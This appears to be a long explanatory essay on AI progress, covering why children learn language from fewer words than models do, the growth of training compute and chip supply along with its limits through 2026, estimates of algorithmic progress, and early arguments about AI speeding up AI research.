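One explanation is that evolution greatly reduced how much people have to learn from experience. Frank describes the view that infants are born with some knowledge of objects, agents and events, or with brain structures that help them acquire it quickly. If so, a network with the right starting structure should be able to learn from as many words as a child encounters, using ordinary training methods, and people should learn fastest when a task fits what they already expect.

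Good evidence supports the second prediction. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues redrew a simple video game so that ladders, keys and enemies no longer looked like what they were. People needed about two minutes for the original and more than 20 for some of the altered versions. The experiment can't show whether the players' expectations came from evolution or childhood experience. Children also learn algebra and reading from a modest number of examples, and evolution can't have prepared them specifically for either.

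ARC-AGI-3 also fits this explanation if training a model corresponds to evolution, as some analysts argue. A model that has already learned from trillions of tokens can pick up a new game in fewer moves than most people. If those analysts are right, comparing a training run with a childhood overstates the human advantage.

Another explanation is that children get better data. They see, hear and touch the things that people talk about, and they can act on the world and watch what happens. Caroline Rowland of the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics particularly emphasises this, according to Technology Networks. If an eye sends the brain ten images a second, each with a million points, as Moravec assumed, a five-year-old who is awake for 12 hours a day has received about 8 × 10^14 points from one eye. That is nearly 50 times the number of tokens in Trinity Large's corpus. Most of these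 points repeat what the child saw a moment earlier, so the amount of new information is much smaller.

If richer data explains the gap, models that also get images or conversation should need far fewer words, and children who lack some of these sources should need more. So far, the evidence for this in language learning is weak. No entry in the image-and-text track of the 2024 BabyLM round beat the organisers' baseline models. Models trained on transcripts of speech to children don't learn better than models trained on other text. Blind children usually learn to talk on a fairly normal schedule, though they still touch things and take part in conversations. Nobody has given a model a whole childhood of sight, sound, touch and conversation, so the explanation has not had a proper test.

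The remaining explanation is that brains learn by a better method. If so, a gap should persist even when a model gets the same data as a child, and better training methods should be able to shrink it without new data. The experiments support the second prediction. EfficientZero needed 500 times less play than DQN, and Kim and colleagues needed about five times less text than the standard recipe. The poor results with child-directed speech are also evidence for a better method, since they suggest that children learn more from the same words.

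This explanation is hard to separate from the one about evolution, because any better learning method in the brain also evolved. The two differ in whether the genome supplies knowledge of the world or only a good way of acquiring it. To tell them apart, researchers would have to train a network that starts with a newborn's wiring but learns by ordinary methods, and nobody knows that wiring in enough detail. Current evidence suggests that children need so few words mainly because of innate structure and better learning methods, rather than richer data.

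### One model, many copies

Whichever of these explanations is right, defenders of large training runs can reply that a developer trains a model once and can then copy it as often as the hardware allows, while every person has to learn from the beginning. The ratios in the first table therefore also give the number of copies at which the computation or energy used in training, divided among the copies, falls to the amount one person's brain uses. With 500 copies of Grok 4, the training computation per copy is no more than a brain uses by the age of 32. Matching the brain's energy use takes 140,000 copies. Popular models serve millions of people, so their training may already have used less computation and energy per copy than a person's brain uses.

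Running the copies takes additional energy. An H100 at full speed does about as much computation as Carlsmith's central estimate for a brain, but it uses 70 times as much power, including its share of servers and cooling. The saving also applies only to skills that the original could learn. If few examples exist, as with a rare disease or a machine that only one factory owns, copying the model doesn't produce more examples. A model also normally loses what it works out during a game or a conversation when the session ends, unless somebody saves its notes or trains it again, whereas a person can build on the same experience for years.

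## How fast computing power grows now and what could slow it, 2023 to 2026

Developers need AI chips both to train models and to run copies of them. The supply of chips has grown very quickly since 2023, but the largest training runs seem to have grown faster still, so each one takes up a rising share of the total. Epoch AI updated most of these rates in November 2026:

| Quantity | Growth per year |
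|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× |
| Cost of a frontier training run | 3.5× |
| Price-performance of AI chips, since 2023 | 1.49× |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× (about 6× in 2023) |
| Computing power of the largest data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3× |

The last rate comes from a separate Epoch AI dataset, in which the record doubles every seven months. The current record holder is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. These "H100-equivalents" compare chips by their peak speed on 8-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

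If spending grows 3.5× and computation per dollar grows 1.49×, training compute should grow about 5.2×. This is only a weak check on the 5× figure, because the rates cover different periods and analysts often calculate a run's cost from its estimated compute. Computation per dollar also grew unevenly, hardly changing until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

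### Fewer figures for the largest models

The figures for chip sales are fairly good. Epoch AI estimates the number of chips sold from manufacturers' financial reports and gives a range for each estimate. For example, it estimates that Nvidia sold about 151,000 H100-type chips in the second quarter of 2023, with a 90% range of 128,000 to 179,000.

Estimates for individual models are much weaker, because most leading companies no longer publish the size of their models or how much data they were trained on. Epoch AI estimated that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26, based only on comments from its developer, Anthropic, that training cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". Its estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for the larger Claude Opus 4 is based on guesses about how much compute an earlier model used and how much bigger the Opus 4 training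 run was.

No published estimate of training compute appears to cover any closed frontier model released in 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) says that data on such models has been limited since early 2025. The largest known training run is still Grok 4's, from 2025, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the trend continued, someone trained a model with about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by mid-2026, but outsiders can't tell whether anyone did. Enough hardware exists to do it, since all of Colossus 2, running for three months at 40% utilization, would perform about 4.7 × 10^27 FLOP.

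GPT-5 clearly broke the pattern. OpenAI had increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered GPT model, and *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP to keep this up. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier in 2025. Most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, whereas growth of 5× a year would have meant 56 times as much by the end of that period. The largest runs did grow that fast, but they often didn't produce the best models.

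### Post-training and longer answers

Developers train a language model in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. In post-training, it learns to give useful answers. Since 2024, much of post-training has been reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and programming. The model writes out long chains of reasoning, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers. Models trained this way are called reasoning models.

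Until about September 2024, pre-training typically took 100 times as much compute as post-training. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a model that needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training under the old methods could be matched with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training under the new ones. This saving, one of several gains in algorithmic efficiency, varies from test to test, but it explains why OpenAI didn't need a larger run.

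OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But experiments on larger models take more time and compute, and post-training needs suitable practice problems, which people have to design or collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were better than OpenAI's at programming. OpenAI chose to post-train a smaller model as much as it could and release it sooner.

Developers can't keep avoiding larger runs this way. By one estimate, they could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it starts at 1% of pre-training compute, it would equal pre-training compute after eight months, and any further increase would add substantially to the total. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026 without a published compute figure that could confirm or refute this.

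Reasoning models also do more computation each time somebody uses them. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers uses about 100 times as much computation as a model of the same size that answers in 100 tokens. Training compute doesn't include this computation, nor does it include experiments. Epoch AI concluded from press reports that experiments took most of OpenAI's compute in 2024. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and training rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5, even though its final training run took less. Developers may also use a large model to write training examples for a small one, and analysts have no agreed rule for whether to count the large model's training too.

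AI capabilities also improved faster during this period. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Companies probably put their best data and researchers into reasoning models, so the gap isn't an exact measure of the effect of reasoning training. But larger final training runs alone can hardly explain the gap, because many of the best models used so little compute.

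### One run's share of the world's chips

If the largest run grows 5× a year and the supply of new chips grows 2.5×, the run's share of the supply doubles every year. The share of all chips in use has risen a little more slowly, because the total stock roughly tripled in 2025. But this can't go on for ever, and a rough calculation shows how much room is left. About 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025, if chips take three months to go from sale to use. In a year at 40% utilization, they would perform

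(1.6 × 10^7) × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 2 × 10^29 FLOP

Training Grok 4 took 1/400 of the computation that all the world's chips could do in a year. If that share doubled every year, a single training run would need all of the world's chips for a year by about 2034. Other limits should slow the growth well before then.

### Longer runs on larger sites

Part of the growth came from training for longer. Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier runs has grown 1.4× a year since 2020. Beyond some point, a longer run produces a worse model, because a developer who has to finish by a certain date can start early, with older chips and methods, or wait for better ones. Suppose algorithms improve 3× a year and price-performance 1.35×, as Epoch AI assumes, or about 4.05× together. If a run keeps the chips and methods it started with, the effective compute from a run of L years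 is proportional to

L × 4.05^(−L)

This is largest when L = 1 / ln 4.05 = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI gives the same median, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. It expects frontier runs to reach the limit around May 2027 (August 2025 to September 2029). After that, training compute would grow only about 3.6× a year unless developers added chips faster.

To keep training compute growing 5× a year, AI companies would probably need to spread their runs over several sites. Until now, a single site could nearly keep up, because the largest site's computing power has grown 3.3× a year and runs have become 1.4× longer each year, which together give 4.6×. Planned sites grow more slowly. Meta's Hyperion, the largest that Epoch AI lists, should have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, whereas growth of 3.3× a year from Colossus 2's 1.5 million would give 6 million. Companies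 may have undiscovered plans, but a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so little time is left to add one for early 2028.

### Taking chips from everyone else

A company can also get more compute by taking a larger share of the existing supply. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from 400,000 a year earlier and 100,000 the year before that. The 2025 total was 10 to 15% of the world's operating AI compute. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier labs at Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's total. The rest went to things like recommending posts and advertisements, generating images, and running models from smaller developers.

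OpenAI's compute grew about 4× a year while the world's grew 3×. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the world's compute and these rates continued for both companies and the world, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow only slightly faster than total compute.

Anthropic and OpenAI are still expanding quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute grows 4× a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's grows 3×. Anthropic agreed to rent all of the Colossus 1 site and part of Colossus 2 from its competitor xAI for up to $15 billion a year. Some of the extra spending reflects higher prices, since the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in early 2026. Much of the new capacity also has to serve customers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch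 Brief* (2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, which leaves fewer chips for training.

### Capital

Investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, about 3% of US GDP, and takes most of the operating profits of the large cloud companies making it. Their investment is growing about 70% a year, and price-performance is improving 1.49× a year. Each year they can therefore buy about 2.5 times as much new compute as the year before (1.7 × 1.49), which matches the growth in chip sales.

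Once the leading developers can no longer take chips from others, their compute could grow 4× a year only if investment grew 2.7× a year, given that compute per dollar grows 1.49× a year (4 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 2.7). Investment would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to $2.7 trillion in 2028 and $7.2 trillion in 2029, more than a fifth of US GDP. Epoch AI considers this possible only if AI has started to speed up economic growth dramatically by then.

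Money is not the immediate problem, though. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) discusses Anthropic, which announced $50 billion of infrastructure in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Investors have since committed $34.5 billion of debt for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips and about $15.2 billion for five data centres. Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, guarantees $30 billion of the TPU debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders charge 5.75% interest on most of the guaranteed debt and 8.5% on the other $4.5 billion.

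Lenders are therefore willing to finance AI companies based on expected revenue. But Broadcom backs the debt because it profits from the chips, so a collapse in demand for AI would hurt both Broadcom and Anthropic. This financing depends heavily on revenue continuing to grow. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. The total is a little inflated, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own share. If the total tripled every year, it would equal the present world economy in about six years, so either growth slows before then or AI transforms the economy.

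### Power

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest training runs of 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts of power. All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would together draw a little over 10 gigawatts. The largest data centres now use about one gigawatt, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the record for a single site has doubled every ten months. At that rate, the largest site would reach 4 gigawatts in mid-2028 and 16 in early 2030.

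The safety report projects that energy companies and developers will be able to support runs of about 10 gigawatts, and concludes that power probably won't stop the growth before the end of the decade. Planned construction supports this. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie, cited by the American Public Power Association, counts 331 gigawatts of announced US data centres, about 40% of them under active development. But new announcements fell by 19% in the first quarter of 2026, partly because regulation and building conditions had become more difficult. Suitable sites are also scarce, because developers need both land and a large grid connection. Anthropic's 1.43 gigawatts of data centres are split among five projects in different places, which can go ahead at the same time.

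The report's outlook for chips is also optimistic. It estimates that by 2030 the industry could make enough to train a model with 100,000 times GPT-4's compute, ten times what it expects if existing growth rates continue. However, growth of 5× a year from 2023 to 2030 would multiply compute by about 78,000, which leaves little room below that maximum.

### Memory chips

Memory is the tightest physical limit at present. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips right beside the processor, because otherwise the processor spends most of its time waiting for data. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025 as this memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins the memory to the processor. The processors were not in short supply.

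Manufacturers can't simply switch production from ordinary memory to high-bandwidth memory, because each bit of high-bandwidth memory uses up the capacity to make about three ordinary bits (Sharma, 2026, *How AI boom is exhausting memory supply, sending RAM prices soaring*). Analysts expected average memory prices to rise by 50 to 55% in the first quarter of 2026.

The shortage may last for years. Maruccia, in *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand*, cites a forecast that supply of high-bandwidth memory will meet only about 60% of demand at the end of 2027. He also reports that output would have to grow 12% a year to close the gap, but will probably grow 7.5%. The 60% and 12% figures probably refer to different kinds of memory, since two years of 12% growth would add only 25%, too little to close a gap that size. Herbst (2026), in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will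 be so bad*, reports that the head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory seller, told Fortune he doesn't expect supply to catch up before late 2028. Sellers benefit if customers believe such warnings and buy early, but the price rises show that the shortage is real.

Computing power for AI is still growing. The total computing power of the TPUs Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's list of recent findings. Epoch AI sees some signs that worldwide growth is slowing to below 2.5× a year, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Newer chips make better use of their memory and connections. The world's capacity to run AI agents, which depends heavily on both, grew 4.6× in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6×.

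Memory makers are building new factories, most of which will open in 2027 or later. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, also considers the risk that the industry will end up with too much capacity. If AI companies cut their spending before the factories open, memory could become cheap again as demand falls.

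## Algorithmic progress measured again, 2025 and 2026

Ho and colleagues' 2024 study covered models up to 2023 and found that better methods cut the training compute needed for a fixed result by a factor of about 2.8 a year. Most estimates based on newer models are higher, some much higher. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that developers found only a few important algorithms, and that much of the measured progress came from using those algorithms in larger training runs or from better data.

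### Fitted lines and statistical models

The simpler method holds capability fixed. An analyst picks a benchmark score and finds the first model that reached it, then each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. The slope of a line fitted to the logarithm of their compute against release date gives the yearly saving. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, did this for models from 2023 to 2025. He measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and fitted lines for 12 different scores. In the median fit, the compute required falls 16-fold a year. An average weighted by his own judgement gives a 57-fold yearly fall, which the title rounds to 60×.

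The other method is to write down a formula that relates capability, compute and time, and fit it to many models at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first needed a measure of capability that would outlast any single benchmark. They collected 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and fitted

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise. σ is the S-shaped curve from the study of image classifiers, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Because many models were scored on several of the benchmarks, the fit can place two models on one scale even if they have no benchmark in common. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index works this way.

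The team then assumed that capability depends on training compute as follows:

C = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here b stands for the quality of the methods. To estimate k, the team compared models that one developer had trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute. They had only 12 models for this, from three generations of Meta's Llama. The yearly rise in b, divided by k, is the logarithm of the yearly saving in compute, so an error in k has a large effect on the estimated saving. For example, if the estimate is a tenfold saving but k is really half as large, the actual saving is a hundredfold.

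*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a different measure of capability, the time horizon estimated by the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each time training compute rose by a given percentage, the horizon lengthened by a roughly constant percentage. Growth in compute therefore explains part of why horizons have lengthened since 2019. Attributing the rest to algorithms gives algorithmic progress of about 3.5× a year.

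*The Price of Progress* (2025), by researchers at MIT, covers the cost of running models rather than the cost of training them. According to Byrnes (2026), who quotes it in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, it looked at open models to exclude the effect of competition on prices, divided out the fall in hardware prices, and found that efficiency improved about 3× a year.

Anson Ho, who led both the 2024 study and the Rosetta Stone paper, reviewed the training estimates in Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026. His best guess for algorithmic progress across all training, including post-training, was 10× a year, though he indicated that he was not confident in the figure.

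| Estimate | Method | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2025), main result | Statistical model | 6× | 2× to 50× (95%, across model families) |
| The same paper, alternative fit | Statistical model | 20× | 7× to 40× (95%) |
| The same paper, check | Fitted lines | 10× | 2× to 400× (lowest and highest) |
| Scher | Fitted lines | 16× (median) | 2× to 200× (80%, for his overall guess of 20×) |
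| Whitfill and colleagues | Statistical model | 3× to 3.5× | 2× to 40× (95%) |
| *The Price of Progress* | Prices of open models | 3× (running costs) | – |
| Anson Ho, 2026 | Judgement | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

### How one odd model can bend a line

Fitted lines often rest on a handful of models. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used about a fifth of the compute for similar performance. In a line fitted through these two models, the compute needed for the same performance falls fivefold a month, which is 5^12, or about 244 million-fold, a year. This assumes Grok 4 used the best methods of its time. If xAI used more compute to make up for less efficient methods, the line mostly measures the difference between the two companies' methods.

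Scher's line for a score of 45 has the same problem. It falls 30,000-fold a year and begins with Grok 3, in February 2025. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score about a week later with far less compute, but methods can't have improved that much in a week. One reader objected that the whole result was due to Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which have a reputation for using compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher removed both models, the weighted average fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×.

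The reader withdrew that claim, but also objected more broadly that a method whose lines range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year can't be reliable. Some of Scher's own checks support this. His line for a score of 10 rests on three models and falls 70-fold a year. When he left out one model at a time, the yearly fall ranged from 1.2-fold to 10 million-fold. The median is much safer than the average, because one extreme line hardly changes it. The two disagreed less about the future than about the method. Scher expected the compute needed to match one of DeepSeek's models to fall 20-fold in the year to September 2026, and the reader expected it to fall 13-fold.

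Statistical models depend less on any single system, but they require assumptions about everyone's methods. The 2024 study's estimate was based on the assumption that methods are equally good everywhere at a given date. Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate could be as low as one-ninth of the estimate.

### Catching up with the frontier

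Scher measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after somebody first reaches it. That rate largely determines how soon smaller companies can build a similar model. Frontier progress is how much better the most capable models would get from improved methods alone. It is harder to measure because measuring it requires training runs that never happened, such as one with 2012 methods and today's compute.

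Catch-up can be faster because followers can learn from the leader's model. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of Google's language model BERT and took 3% of the compute to train. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT itself. Distillation reduces the compute needed to copy an existing capability, but it doesn't let a developer surpass the best existing model with the same compute.

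Reasoning models complicate the comparison further. Scher checked his result by comparing two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with a tenth of the training compute, a rate of about 40× a year. But the newer model is a reasoning model, so it costs more to run despite being smaller. Ho and Berg, whose 2025 estimate Epoch AI cites, put the gain from early reasoning models at roughly 10× on GPQA and MATH, two tests of science and mathematics. This gain comes partly from spending more on running the models. Developers can also switch from ordinary models to reasoning models only once, so a rate that includes the switch, as Scher's does, may not continue.

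### Taking a modern model apart

DeepSeek-V3 came out nearly six years after OpenAI's GPT-2. At 10× a year, the compute needed for the same result would have fallen about a million-fold in that time. But both models are Transformers with broadly similar designs, and Ho thought algorithms alone were unlikely to explain such a gain.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT looked for the changes behind the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study had estimated for the previous decade. They replaced parts of a small modern Transformer with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. The parts included the function each unit applies to its input, the way the network marks token positions, the steps that keep numbers within a stable range, and the rule for adjusting parameters. Most of the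 modern parts saved less than half the compute, and common schedules for reducing the size of the adjustments made almost no difference.

The savings also overlap. Gundlach's team included the replacement of the LSTM, the standard design for language before the Transformer. An LSTM has no attention step. It reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. Multiplying all the separate savings predicts a 21.7-fold gain over an LSTM, but the improvements together gave only 7.9-fold. The team then added published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs (2×), better data (3×) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6×):

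7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6 ≈ 76

This is about 1/290 of the gain they were trying to explain.

### Two innovations that grow with scale

These experiments used very little compute, so the team tested whether the gains grow in larger runs. They trained LSTMs with up to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with up to 29 million. The avoidable part of the loss fell in proportion to compute^(−0.067) for LSTMs and compute^(−0.093) for Transformers. Ten times the compute removes about 14% of an LSTM's avoidable loss and 19% of a Transformer's. The Transformer's advantage roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. In the first version of the paper, the advantage was 6.3× at 10^15 FLOP and 26× at 3 × 10^16. The revised version compares the two designs at fixed levels of loss and reports an advantage of 7.9× at the higher loss and 29× at the lower.

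A 2017-style Transformer improved with compute almost as fast as a modern one, so the changes to its parts since then seem to save about the same proportion of compute at any scale. The other innovation whose gain grows with scale is the change from Kaplan's rule to Hoffmann's for dividing compute between parameters and data. By the team's formula, this change cuts the compute needed 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and about 7-fold at 10^23 FLOP, because the models that the two rules recommend differ more as compute increases.

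Extending these results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the team's figure for notable models in 2023, gives

352 (LSTM to Transformer) × 3.7 (Kaplan to Hoffmann) × 2.6 (the rest) ≈ 3,400

The paper's unrounded total is 3,360×, or 2.1× a year from 2012 to 2023. The two scale-dependent innovations account for 88% of this total on a logarithmic scale. The paper's first version extended the results to 10^23 FLOP and found a total of more than 20,000×, which seemed to explain all of the earlier estimate. The revised total is smaller than that estimate by a factor of 6.5.

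If this is right, part of the apparently steady progress came from one old discovery becoming more valuable as training runs grew. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses the paper's earlier figures to calculate that efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 with the actual growth in compute, but would have risen only 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Nearly all of that 155-fold gain comes from the switch to Transformers.

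The measured rate of progress and effective compute also depend on the algorithm used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at 2×, which means no progress by that measure.

A statistical study can in principle separate the two effects. Its data from after 2018 include many Transformers of different sizes and dates, so if later models were no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute, a good fit should find no algorithmic progress. But compute rose so closely with time that the data can barely separate them.

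If algorithmic gains depend on scale, algorithmic progress would also depend on the growth of compute, which would affect whether AI systems could speed up AI research without more hardware. Whitfill and colleagues instead assume that progress depends on compute because developers need it for the experiments that find better algorithms. Using OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028, they project that an AI able to complete month-long tasks half the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029.

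### A long extrapolation

The experiments behind the 3,360-fold figure took three days on eight V100 chips. Epoch AI notes that the original experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and below 10^17 for LSTMs, so the first version extrapolated its results by about five orders of magnitude. Over that distance, small errors in the exponents can cause large errors in the total. When Gundlach's team changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% either way, keeping the measured results at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×.

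Another weakness is that a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale up Transformers but have published little on scaling LSTMs. The paper also took its 2× for mixture-of-experts from other studies and treated it as constant. Forethought cites two higher estimates, 7× at 10^22 FLOP and 20× at 10^20, in which the gain grows with compute. The two are badly inconsistent, but either would raise the total and make even more of it depend on scale.

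I think the paper's general finding is more reliable than its total. The Transformer's advantage grew within the range the team measured, and similar experiments on speech had found the same pattern. Nobody has trained an LSTM with 10^22 FLOP to check whether the advantage reaches the hundreds.

### Better data

The rival explanation is that most of the progress came from training data. Beren Millidge, whose argument Epoch AI summarises, points out that developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered text and to synthetic data, which AI models write. Developers also pay well for data. Surge AI, a data supplier, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025.

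Patel and Han (2026) tested this directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public training recipe and a public dataset. They then used the recipes to train models on the different datasets, with up to 10^19 FLOP per run, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Going from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one improved results as much as a 12-fold increase in compute. Going from the GPT-2 recipe to that of OLMo-2, a recent open model, improved them as much as a 3.7-fold increase.

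Changing both at once gave 1.57× a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the separate savings would give 44-fold (12 × 3.7), so they seem to overlap at this scale, although Patel and Han describe the two effects as mostly independent. The combined rate is also much lower than most of the estimates in the table. Patel and Han offer several reasons, including that small runs don't capture gains that depend on scale and that different data would do better on other benchmarks.

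The result may also exaggerate the role of data at the frontier. A small model can't absorb much, so it benefits from careful selection, while a large one may do better with more text of lower quality. Forethought cites a study that found filtering helps less as compute grows and that, with enough compute, not filtering at all works best. On the other hand, the experiment may understate the role of data because it left out synthetic data and the expert-written examples that companies buy. Patel and Han also think the main value of better recipes, which small-scale measurements of compute savings don't capture, was in making very large runs possible by keeping training stable and spreading it over many chips.

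### Byrnes's reading

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who says he has no experience training language models, thinks people have conflated several kinds of progress. He estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm, excluding the Transformer and the correction to Kaplan's rule, have raised training efficiency less than 10-fold since 2018, or about 30% a year. His first guess was 3- to 5-fold, but he raised it after a reader listed 15 techniques that Gundlach's team had not tested, many of them too recent for a study that ended in 2023.

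Byrnes attributes much of the remaining progress to better data, techniques for handling long texts, and engineering that makes better use of a given chip. The engineering gains have a ceiling, since no chip can run at more than 100% of its peak speed. He also suspects that some insiders count them twice. For example, if a company buys more chips and its utilization drops from 60% to 40%, engineers who restore it to 60% might call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but the growth in chips already includes it. Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was about 4× a year. Byrnes calls that rate implausible because it would compound to 16,000-fold over seven years. One reader replied that Amodei had given a current rate, not an average over that period.

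Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a small open model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. It costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes divides the 600-fold saving like this:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (engineering) × 8 (data) = 600

He chose the factors to fit the total, so this shows only that his account is possible. Excluding hardware gains, the saving is 100-fold in seven years, or 1.9× a year. That is far below 10× a year, but GPT-2 is an easy target by current standards, and progress towards easy targets has often looked slower.

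### What neither explanation covers

Algorithms whose gains depend on scale can't easily explain progress made without more compute. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on the MMLU exam questions, although the two took about the same compute to train. Epoch AI calculates a gain of 2 to 5× a year from this comparison. Capabilities also kept improving in the year before Ho's review, while training compute grew little. Better data and training for reasoning explain both observations more naturally.

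The 2024 study measured how well models predict a few fixed texts, such as Wikipedia articles. Byrnes argues that better training data helps only slightly with this, so it can't explain most of the improvement the study found. Some of the newer studies still found rapid progress after trying to exclude distilled models and models trained on large amounts of synthetic data. But these exclusions are unreliable because developers often don't disclose how they trained a model.

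Ho believes that both explanations are partly right, but he isn't sure that either fits the numbers. Experiments that vary algorithms and data together in much larger runs could settle the question. A single run at 10^22 FLOP would take a thousand times as much compute as Patel and Han's largest.

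## Whether AI doing AI research would speed progress up, 1965 to 2026

People directed the research behind nearly all the algorithmic progress measured so far. If AI systems took over that research, each improvement in AI would also make them better at it, and progress could keep speeding up even without more hardware. Such acceleration, called a software intelligence explosion, would require AI systems to get better at research faster than the remaining problems get harder.

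### Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the best-known early version of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses every person in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design better machines, and Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

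The first step follows from Good's definition, but the second doesn't. A machine that is twice as good at research may still take longer to find the next improvement if that improvement is three times as hard to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection and adds that the feedback could also stall for lack of some other input, such as data or chips.

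In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky used human evolution as evidence about how fast the difficulty rises. Human brains have roughly tripled in size since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees about six million years ago. Natural selection had neither more time nor larger populations for the later improvements than for the earlier ones, yet it produced a species that does science. Yudkowsky argued that this could not have happened so quickly if better brains had become steeply harder to find.

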